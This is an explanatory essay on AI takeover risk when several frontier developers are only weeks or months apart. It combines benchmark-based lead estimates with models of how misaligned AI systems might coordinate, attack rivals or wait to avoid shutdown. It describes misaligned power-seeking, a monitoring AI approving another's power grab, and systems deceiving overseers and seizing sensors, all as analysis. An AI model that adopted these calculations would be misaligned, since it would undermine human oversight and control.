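# Narrow capability gaps and the risk of several independently misaligned frontier AI systems

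## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the handful of organisations whose AI systems are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI worry that such a system may come to pursue goals its developers never intended, and that a capable enough system could then take control away from people. The classic version of this worry concerns a single system, but several developers now have systems of similar capability, so the same danger might arise in several places at nearly the same time.

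In one scenario, a developer is three years ahead of everyone else when it builds a system that outperforms people at almost all mental work. Nobody else has anything that can counter it. If that system has the wrong goals, the future depends on what it does and whether its developer can contain it. In a second scenario, three developers reach the same point within a few weeks of one another, and two of the three systems have wrong goals that differ from each other. One of those two might move first and win, or they might agree to share what they gain, or they might ruin each other's plans. The third system might help people stop them both, if anybody can tell which of the three to trust.

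A developer's lead is how long before a rival it reaches some capability, which is also the rival's lag. The capability gap is the difference in what their best systems can do at one moment. Suppose one developer's system has just become able to finish software jobs that take an expert a week, while a rival's system can finish jobs that take a day and will reach week-long jobs in three months. The lead is three months, and the gap is the difference between a day's work and a week's. If progress speeds up, the gap can widen while the lead stays at three months, so a short lead doesn't by itself mean that the rivals are evenly matched.

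### Misalignment, takeover and takeoff

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Researchers distinguish between outer and inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the developers choose a bad target for training and the system learns it faithfully. For example, a city that trains a system to reduce reported crime may get one that stops people from reporting crimes. In inner misalignment, the system learns some other goal because pursuing it happened to score well in training. Gaining influence helps with many tasks, so a system can end up valuing influence for its own sake. Researchers usually compare this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people care about many things besides having children. With either kind of misalignment, a capable system may know what people want and still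 act on a different goal.

A misaligned AI system will not necessarily "go rogue", a phrase the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses for seeking power in ways nobody intended. The second essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, published in 2025, sets out what else has to be true. The system has to make plans and carry them out, and it has to care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. Going rogue also has to be the better option by the system's own standards. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of success, which would bring her about $10 million and a life on the run. Whether she tries depends on how content she is in her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid failing. A misaligned AI system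 faces much the same calculation. Rivals affect that calculation because they may get in the way, and any partner will want a share.

Takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals people do not share make the most important decisions about the future. It can happen gradually, without a coup. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario in which firms and public bodies hand more and more work to systems that optimize for measurable targets, until people have lost most of their control without any clear moment when they lost it. People may survive this but no longer decide much.

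Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) fixed much of the field's vocabulary, sorted takeoffs by length. As Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, her reading-group notes on the book, recounts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's model of the process is a single equation:

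rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to get results from that effort. At first the effort comes from people. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so optimisation power grows as the system improves. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and it grows even faster if recalcitrance falls instead.

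Grace did not find the case for a fast takeoff convincing. She thought the weak step was the assumption that a human-level system is already near crossover. She imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend half a percent of their working hours on searches, the improvement saves them about 0.05% of their time, which is a very weak feedback loop. Her example predates AI systems that write software, which contribute far more to their makers' research than a search engine did. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, includes the full automation of coding and superintelligence among its key milestones. The group defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Milestones like these suit a race better than Bostrom's categories do, because one can measure how many weeks the second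 developer is behind the first at each milestone.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In the first of the two cases, the three-year lead matters because it might give one system what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (as quoted by Carlsmith). The advantage depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

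Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post on Bostrom's chapter about decisive strategic advantage, argued about whether anyone has ever had one. Joshua Fox proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas, in which a few hundred men with better technology brought down large empires. Others answered that the conquests owed much to European diseases and to the many local rebels who joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied some years later that an AI system would have such help too, since it could advise one human faction against another and end up in charge. Fox also suggested the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb. One reader doubted that a few bombs would have broken the Soviet Union, which had survived the losses of 1941 and 1942. Grace pointed out that the United States was already a large part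 of the world, whereas a small group inside it could hardly have won that way.

These examples are all imperfect, but they show why the speed of change matters, and Kokotajlo built an argument on it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He was responding to people who expect gradual progress across many projects, with close rivals and coalitions balancing the leader. He argued that at several points in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. If AI makes change 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. He put the chance that a single project could reach a decisive advantage, even under gradual progress, at 30% or more.

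Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and his conclusion also assumes that leaks and spying would not speed up along with everything else. Even on his own figures, though, a three-week lead is far too small. At a hundredfold speed-up, it corresponds to roughly six years of industrial-era progress, which was a serious advantage in some wars but not enough to defeat all the other great powers together.

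A decisive advantage also simplifies the employee's calculation. Carlsmith notes that a system nearly certain of success has little reason to fear failure, and that if it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that violates none of its scruples. It then only needs to have some use for a world under its control. Without such an advantage, the inference from "power would be useful" to "the system will try to take over" is much weaker, and we have to examine the system's actual options. Systems with close rivals are mostly in this situation.

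### Outcomes with one power and with several

In a unipolar outcome, one system or actor holds decisive power. The idea goes back to the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A world government with those powers would qualify, so a unipolar outcome does not have to be an AI takeover. In a multipolar outcome, several systems or actors hold power and none can dominate the rest. Today's great powers are an example.

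A multipolar outcome is not necessarily safe, because the powers may check one another without any benefit to people. Suppose several very capable AI systems dominate the world, each maximising the clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, but people can't compete with any of them, and the future is devoted to producing clicks. This outcome is both multipolar and a takeover. Conversely, a single project may be able to take over the world without doing so. Kokotajlo pictures a project in this position that aligns its AI and helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

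### Takeovers by one system and by many

The best-known takeover scenarios differ in their speed, how many systems take over, and what kind of misalignment those systems have. Speed here means whether capabilities jump suddenly, far faster than past progress would suggest.

| What happens | Speed | Systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
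| Several systems become superintelligent within months, each runs an industry, and they divide up the Earth to avoid conflict | Fast | Many | Outer |
| Systems across the economy pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and people gradually lose control | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Systems learn to make the world look good to their overseers, and finally seize the sensors | Slow | Many | Outer |
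| Systems maximise production until they use up the water and air that people need | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Systems with unrelated goals behave well until a war or disaster gives them an opening | Slow | Many | Inner |
| One system among many buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls away from the rest | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

These variables distinguish the scenarios, but they leave out the two that matter most when there are three developers. The first is how similar the systems are in their learning algorithms, training data and goals. The second is whether they coordinate or conflict with one another. These two variables interact. Systems that happen to have learned similar goals, or that are good at cooperating, can pool their resources and take control while each is still too weak to do it alone.

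Carlsmith addresses the same topic by asking how many AI systems have to seek power before people lose it. In unilateral power-seeking, one is enough. When several are needed, the power-seeking is coordinated if the systems work together to make the attempt succeed. For example, an AI system assigned to monitor another might recognise a grab for power and approve it anyway. The two need not communicate, provided each correctly anticipates what the other will do. In uncoordinated power-seeking, systems go rogue independently. For example, company A's frontier model goes rogue, people turn to company B's model for help in stopping it, and then company B's model goes rogue too, without having helped the first or expected any help from it.

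Counting the systems is awkward because thousands of copies of one model can run at once. Carlsmith, with some misgivings, treats each copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) as a separate AI, though if one copy escapes and then multiplies, he would still call the result unilateral. He cares less about the count than about how easily the systems can coordinate, how much they would want to, and how strongly misalignment in one is correlated with misalignment in another. Copies of one model will usually share goals, unless each copy cares only about itself, while systems from different companies may have to strike a deal to coordinate. So for rival developers, it is usually more useful to distinguish between companies' models than between copies of the same model.

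A takeover that needs several systems requires more explanation than one that needs a single system, because all the relevant systems have to be misaligned. For a coordinated takeover, as Carlsmith points out, one must also explain how the systems manage to coordinate and why doing so serves their goals, given that partners with different goals have to divide what they gain. One must also explain why they wouldn't instead make a deal with people that leaves people a real share of power. An uncoordinated takeover is harder to explain if the second system goes rogue long after the first, because people have had time to catch and correct the first.

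Near-simultaneous arrival removes only part of that last difficulty, because two systems that arrive in the same month need not rebel in the same month. Carlsmith suggests that a war or a natural disaster could improve every system's chances at once, prompting them to act together. He also suggests that one system's visible attempt could set off the others, either because they want a share of the winnings or because a failed rebellion would leave them worse placed. Such an uprising starts uncoordinated and can become a coalition without any prior communication. The longer list of conditions does not prove that takeovers by many systems are less likely, and Carlsmith expects the single dominant system to be the easier danger to avoid.

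The two misaligned systems in the second case could follow any of these patterns. Knowing the pattern wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome, since partners in a coordinated takeover might share power afterwards or fight until one is left. The outcome depends on a series of questions, and the answer to each affects the next. How close are the developers, in time and in capability? If they are close, do their dangerous systems arrive almost together, or does a fast takeoff turn a few weeks' lead into a gap nobody can close? How does the race affect the care each developer takes with its own system? If one system turns out misaligned, how likely is it that the others are too, and in the same way? Would misaligned rivals fight, bargain or hold one another back? And what would people be left with afterwards?

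## How far apart the leading developers are

In late 2026, the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are between a few weeks and a few months apart. The best Chinese developers are about four to nine months further back on most measures. These figures come from tests of public models and can shift by months depending on the method used to convert test scores into time.

### Turning scores into time

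The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find when the frontier first passed its best score. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Moonshot was five months behind. The leader on the day of Moonshot's release was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7, so the capability gap was about six points. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so an average over several months is more informative than the lag on any single date.

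The ECI exists because individual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, wear out. Once every new model scores close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI gets round this by giving each model one capability number and each benchmark two numbers of its own, a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is then:

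score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 158 should score 83%, and one at 142 should score 17%. A statistical fit estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a capability score.

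Epoch set the index's scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch noted that when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. On that basis, a model eight points behind another can complete tasks about a third as long.

Small differences in score mean little, because the scores are uncertain and Epoch refits them as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro's plausible scores range from 151 to 161. The score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 around the start of 2026 to 146.5 by May, although the model hadn't changed.

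### Time at the top and the size of a lead

The top-ranked model on the ECI changes often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the top place by June 2026, and these models held it for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

Several of those changes in first place were between models from the same company, so they don't show that the leader is usually seven weeks ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro, and two months later GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with a score only half a point higher. If we count companies instead of models, OpenAI held first place for about seven months, from April to November 2025. But a company can hold first place that long with a rival only a point behind the whole time.

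A better measure of a lead is how long each rival took to match a score after one developer first reached it. The results below use Epoch's scores from May 2026 and treat scores within one point of each other as equal.

| Model that set the mark | ECI | Days until rivals matched it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 147.3 | Google 62, Anthropic 166 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Google 103, Anthropic 109 |
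| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | OpenAI 23, Anthropic 79 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 155.9 | Anthropic 0, Google 14 |

Three companies reached about the same level within two weeks of each other in February 2026, whereas less than a year earlier the slowest of them had needed more than five months to catch up. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, especially since release dates are irregular and depend partly on marketing. The order of the three also changes. Google was level with Anthropic and OpenAI in February but had fallen well behind both by the summer.

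Anthropic and OpenAI were still very close in September. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Frontier models usually take about seven weeks to gain two points, but these two came out within days of each other. A separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gave them the same score.

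By November both companies had newer models, and Google had caught up again. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with about 62 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, so Google took at most ten or eleven weeks to match that model. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored slightly higher than Carbon. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that those two models also lead Epoch's own index, though neither did Epoch's office tasks well enough to meet its standard for an employee.

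### Open-weight and Chinese models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch found that from January to May 2026, the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Eight points should take longer than four months. Epoch AI measured the frontier's growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. Estimates that start in April 2024 are closer to 15.5 points a year, which would make it a little over six months.

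The discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for when a follower has caught up. Epoch recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results, which gives each model a range of possible scores. An open-weight model counts as level with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the follower's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months, which agrees with the simple division. The four-month figure therefore rests on a lenient test. The rule also makes the lag look shorter when the scores are noisier.

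Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lag is longer than the one for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Chinese comparison uses a stricter rule, requiring scores to be within one point. It also covers the period after the release of GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed for 14 months, until May 2024. Some of the best open-weight models in those years came from Meta, an American company, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

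The seven-month average only runs to around the start of 2026. Moonshot released its next flagship, Kimi K3, in July. It ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis published that month, argued that this index relies heavily on short coding and office tasks. The analysis instead calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

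The same analysis also estimated when Chinese developers would reach the level of Mythos Preview, the strongest model Anthropic had announced by then. Extending the trends of Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai gave late December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. This forecast rests on a few data points per company, and the plausible range is about 6.6 to 12.5 months. The estimate is nearly twice as long as the backward-looking lag, which measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. For anyone worried about a dangerous capability spreading, the forward-looking lag is the relevant one because it measures how long the leader's current level will stay out of reach.

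The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, and it solved 46% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 11 weeks older, solved 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 79%. A gap on one benchmark can't be converted directly into a lead in months, but these scores don't suggest that DeepSeek had caught up.

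### What public scores miss

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and fifteen weeks before the public could use Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI score. Leads between developers last weeks, so delays this long are enough to change the ranking. Public scores could overstate or understate the gaps between American developers, since each may have unreleased models. They probably understate how far Chinese developers are behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that American companies test more thoroughly for safety before release, which could make the true lag another month longer than the scores show.

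Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on similar material. Tests with private questions are harder to prepare for. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly four to six months where the questions were public and by eight to ten where they were private. Hosting problems may explain some of the difference, because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

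Models with similar overall scores can also differ by subject. In September GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and had a record score of 170 on the ECI's mathematics scale, but it scored 164 on software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. The differences can be larger on narrow professional work. In *DAYJOB*, a test of tax preparation by the data company Surge AI, Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%, although GPT-6 Astra's overall ECI score is two points higher.

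Kimi K3 is a more extreme case, with a lag that ranged from nothing to more than seven months depending on the task. It matched the best public model at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

The abilities that matter most in a race are those that help build the next model. A developer that is months behind overall may be nearly level in one of these, such as writing efficient kernels, which let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. General indexes aren't designed to detect this. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models in eleven fields, including AI systems improving AI. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, on which much AI research depends.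 Even a perfect public test of research ability would miss the unreleased models that a developer's own researchers use.

### Why the gaps stay small

Following is easier than leading, because the first developer to reach a capability has to find out which of many ideas work, while the next one knows that it can be done and roughly where to look. Following can also take far less computation. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, and by Epoch's estimates Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation to train it. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be off by a large factor to change the conclusion. Using more computation doesn't guarantee first place either. Epoch thinks xAI used more than seven times as much on Grok 4 as OpenAI did on GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower.

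Researchers also carry knowledge between developers when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In 2025 Meta rebuilt its AI effort around a new laboratory and hired researchers from several rivals. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released that April before the rebuild, was about seven months behind the frontier. Muse Spark, released a year later, was two months behind. Meta also spent heavily on computing power, so hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement, but Meta had few other ways to learn so quickly what its rivals knew.

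Other ideas spread through published papers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, but did not publish the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and a paper on how to train one, so any developer could then use the method. Most developers also buy or rent similar chips from a few suppliers, so a better chip helps several of them at once.

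Stealing a model's weights would close the gap fastest, because whoever copies the files has the whole model without doing any research. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. A thief would still need enough chips to run a frontier model at scale and would not have the expertise to build its successor, so the gap would close on the day of the theft and then start to grow again.

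### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and a developer can do it without breaking into a rival's systems. It can send millions of questions to the rival's public model and train its own model on the answers. If the rival's model is stronger, the developer can also use it to grade the weaker model's work. Training on the answers may pass on some of the rival model's faults as well as its abilities.

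On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

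Hardly anyone denies that distillation happens, but people disagree about how much it explains. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The public evidence can't settle this. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* looked for when large-scale distillation might have begun, and found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had been rising faster than American ones since some point between August and October 2025. That is consistent with large-scale distillation, but equally consistent with companies tuning their models to a popular index, or with the ordinary advantage of following. The comparison also selected the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which exaggerates the effect.

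A developer can't distil a model it has no access to. If distillation is the main reason the gap between Chinese and American companies is narrow, Chinese companies should take much longer to match models that American companies don't release publicly. Mythos Preview might have been a test of this, since Anthropic gave only selected partners access to it. But within about two months Anthropic had released Fable 5, which was nearly as good and available for anyone to query.

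### What could widen the gaps

Secrecy would slow most of these channels. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, rivals would lose the outputs they distil and would know less about what is possible. Outsiders would also lose their means of measuring the lead, so it could widen without their noticing. Strict limits on what departing employees may share would slow rivals further, though they are hard to enforce.

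The figures for Kimi K2.5 understate how much computing power matters after training. A company with a million of the newest chips can run many more copies of its model, and run them faster, than a company with the same model and older chips. Both companies would get the same ECI score. If the copies are doing research, the first company will soon have the better model as well.

AI-accelerated research could lengthen a lead, but the leader would have to get more out of its model than a rival later gets out of an equally able one, for example by running more copies. Otherwise, a rival that builds such a model three months later speeds up by the same amount and stays three months behind. Keeping the model private also helps the leader, because a rival could use a public model for its own research months before it could have built anything as good.

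## When a short lead means several dangerous systems at once

Suppose one developer builds a dangerously capable and misaligned system on 1 March, and a rival is on course to build another by 22 March. Both systems will then exist unless something stops one of them during those three weeks. The first system might disable the rival's project, or people might discover that the first system is misaligned, suspect the same of the rival's, and halt both. If they shut down only the first, the rival still finishes its system by 22 March and takes the lead.

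People would struggle to do all that in three weeks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, finding out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Investigators would work faster in an emergency, but their question would also be harder, because a misaligned system may hide its goals.

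If leads last only weeks, people probably can't count on dealing with the first dangerous system before a second exists. Whether a second ever exists depends mostly on how fast the first can act.

### Lag, attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in a draft paper on the polarity problem, their name for the question of how likely a single power-seeking system is to end up without rivals. Their model has four durations.

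- Takeoff time runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to attack or defend. This is a narrower meaning of "takeoff" than the usual one, because the system need not be superintelligent at the end of it.
- Attack time is how long a system then needs to plan and carry out an attack. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place.
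- Defence time is how long a system needs to plan and put in place a defence.
- Lag time is how long after the first system's takeoff the second one's begins.

If we start the clock when the first system's takeoff begins, its earliest attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The second system's defence is ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and the defence time. The first system prevails if its attack comes earlier:

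takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that both takeoffs last equally long, so the takeoff time cancels out:

attack time < lag time + defence time

For example, suppose an attack takes four months, a defence takes two, and the lag is one month. If takeoff lasts a year, the attack comes in month 16 and the defence is ready in month 15. If takeoff lasts a month, the attack comes in month 5 and the defence is ready in month 4. The second system is ready a month before the attack in both cases, so in this model a faster takeoff brings the confrontation forward without changing who wins.

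The inequality favours the first system. A rival that can defend itself exactly as fast as the first system can attack will still lose, because it starts late. If defending takes longer than attacking, the first system wins even with almost no lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the first system wins before the second has finished its takeoff. The second system has a chance only if the attack takes longer than the lag and the defence combined.

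This gives a quick way to turn rough beliefs into a probability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to be months, expects attacks and defences to take days, and thinks a defence takes about half as long as an attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the first system prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
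| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Depends on the exact times |

The four certain cases add up to 92%. That is a lower bound, because the first system would also prevail in some of the remaining 8%. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The total is so high because the imagined person believes that attacks take days while lags take months.

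### A worked example in months

Probability distributions give an exact answer where the table gives only a bound. Suppose all three times are independent and normally distributed, in months. Attack time has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, defence time has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lag has a standard deviation of 0.5. The first system prevails when this margin is above zero:

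margin = lag time + defence time − attack time

The mean of the margin is the mean lag plus 2 minus 4, and its standard deviation is √(0.5² + 1² + 1.5²), or about 1.87. With a mean lag of one month, the average margin is −1, a little over half a standard deviation below zero, so the first system prevails about 30% of the time.

| Mean lag | Chance that the first system prevails |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 30% |
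| 2 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 70% |
| 6 months | 98% |

The three leading developers are a few weeks to a few months apart, and the chance that a trailing developer's system never plays a part changes fastest in that range. Under these assumptions, that chance more than doubles when a developer slips from one month behind to three.

Whether a lag is short, however, depends on how long an attack takes. If attacks and defences were both ten times faster, with attacks averaging twelve days and defences six, a one-month lag would give the first system about a 93% chance of success. A lag of a few weeks leads to several systems at once if a system needs months to disable its rivals, but it may well lead to only one if a few days are enough.

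Nobody has measured how long such an attack would take. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally, mainly from evidence in computer security, that attacking will be faster than defending. If a rival's software has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each have time to find one, the defender has a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker uses. The defender becomes reasonably safe only after finding nearly all of them. The balance may therefore shift towards defence when both sides invest heavily, as very capable systems could. A system that cannot reach the internet at first will need longer to attack or defend.

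The lag depends on how many developers are competing, because long gaps between one arrival and the next are less common when there are more of them. It also depends on whether capabilities grow smoothly, because a sudden jump that one developer makes first could leave the others far behind, even if they were level a month earlier.

### Whether a system would choose to attack

So far the first system attacks automatically. A system that weighs its options would compare the value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. Let *p* be its own estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed. It attacks if:

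*p* × value of victory + (1 − *p*) × value of failure > value of not attacking

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the system, living alongside a rival is worth 40, and a failed attack is worth 0. The system will attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40%. In the worked example, it would hold back with a one-month lag, when its chance is 30%, and attack with a three-month lag, when its chance is 70%. If a failed attack were worth 35, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and the system would attack in both cases.

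The harm an attacker would suffer if it failed therefore matters as much as the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention two such harms, lost trade with the rival and retaliation. They conclude that unless a failed attack would seriously harm the attacker, the first system will almost always attack and the second will almost always defend. The second defends because doing so takes only some resources from its other projects, while a successful attack on an undefended system would end those projects permanently.

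Their model leaves out human overseers. An AI system that tries to sabotage a rival company and fails has probably alerted its own developer as well as the rival, and the developer can still shut it down or retrain it. That threat weakens as systems become harder to shut down, so the earliest dangerous systems may have more reason to wait than later ones.

The second system could also attack. It starts late, so it wins only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the first system's defence time. In the worked example with a one-month lag, that happens about 5% of the time if the first system works on defence. If the first system attacks instead, it may destroy the second before the second is ready.

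A system may not know whether it is first or second. Suppose it is sure that the lag is about a month but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Its chance of winning by attacking falls to about 18% at best, halfway between the 30% it would have if ahead and the 5% if behind. It also gains a reason to defend itself, since a system ahead of it may already be preparing an attack. This uncertainty deters less when the gap is long. With a six-month lag, a system that doesn't know whether it leads still has nearly an even chance of being far ahead.

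Developers already create this kind of uncertainty by using their best models internally for weeks or months before announcing them. This secrecy might make a first attack less likely, but it also prevents people from seeing who is ahead.

A third competitor makes sole victory harder, because the first system has to defeat every rival. If the worked example also included a system two months behind the first, the first system would have a 50% chance against that system alone and a 30% chance against the one a month behind. Its chance of defeating both would be about 15% if it had to mount two separate attacks with independent timings, or about 24% if a single attack could hit both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that splitting resources between targets would also slow each attack down, and that every extra rival is another potential attacker to defend against.

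### What happens when the assumptions fail

Takeoff time no longer cancels out if the two systems take off at different speeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest this could happen because the constraints that keep a system aligned might make it slightly less capable, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Suppose the second developer is a month behind and its safety work adds two months to its system's takeoff. It is then effectively three months behind, and the first system's chance of prevailing rises from 30% to 70%. A careful developer that starts a month ahead and takes the same two extra months ends up a month behind. A modest difference in care can therefore decide which system arrives first in a close race, but not in a race with a three-year lead.

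The basic model also counts an attack only if it disempowers the rival for good, and counts a defence as complete only if it works against all later attacks. Real break-ins are seldom so final. A company might restore a sabotaged AI system from an offline copy within days, so the attack would lengthen the lag without ending the race. The first system could then try again, which would turn the single confrontation in the basic model into a series. A rival that noticed the preparations would also have a better idea of when it needed to defend itself, whereas in the basic model each system has to choose without knowing what the other has chosen.

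Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the systems will not bargain. If they did, and the deal held, several of them would remain in place. Even if the first system defeated every other AI system, it would not have taken over, because people would still control the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict with people would look more like a conventional war, with no obvious equivalent of the lag.

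### How a constant lag becomes a wider gap

In the basic model, an attack either certainly works or certainly fails, and only the timing matters. Bostrom thought the relative strength of the two systems also matters, and gave the example of a project with a six-month lead. Its system takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover point, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The follower, which started six months later, reaches crossover in month 15, three months after the leader has finished. In this case a six-month lead is enough for a decisive strategic advantage, because progress after crossover is so fast.

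Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of capability growth doesn't change the lag, the attack time or the defence time, so it doesn't change the outcome in their model. This is true of the model, but it depends on a superintelligent attacker needing as long against a human-level defender as against an equal. They acknowledge that the reply no longer holds once the chance of success depends on each side's capability.

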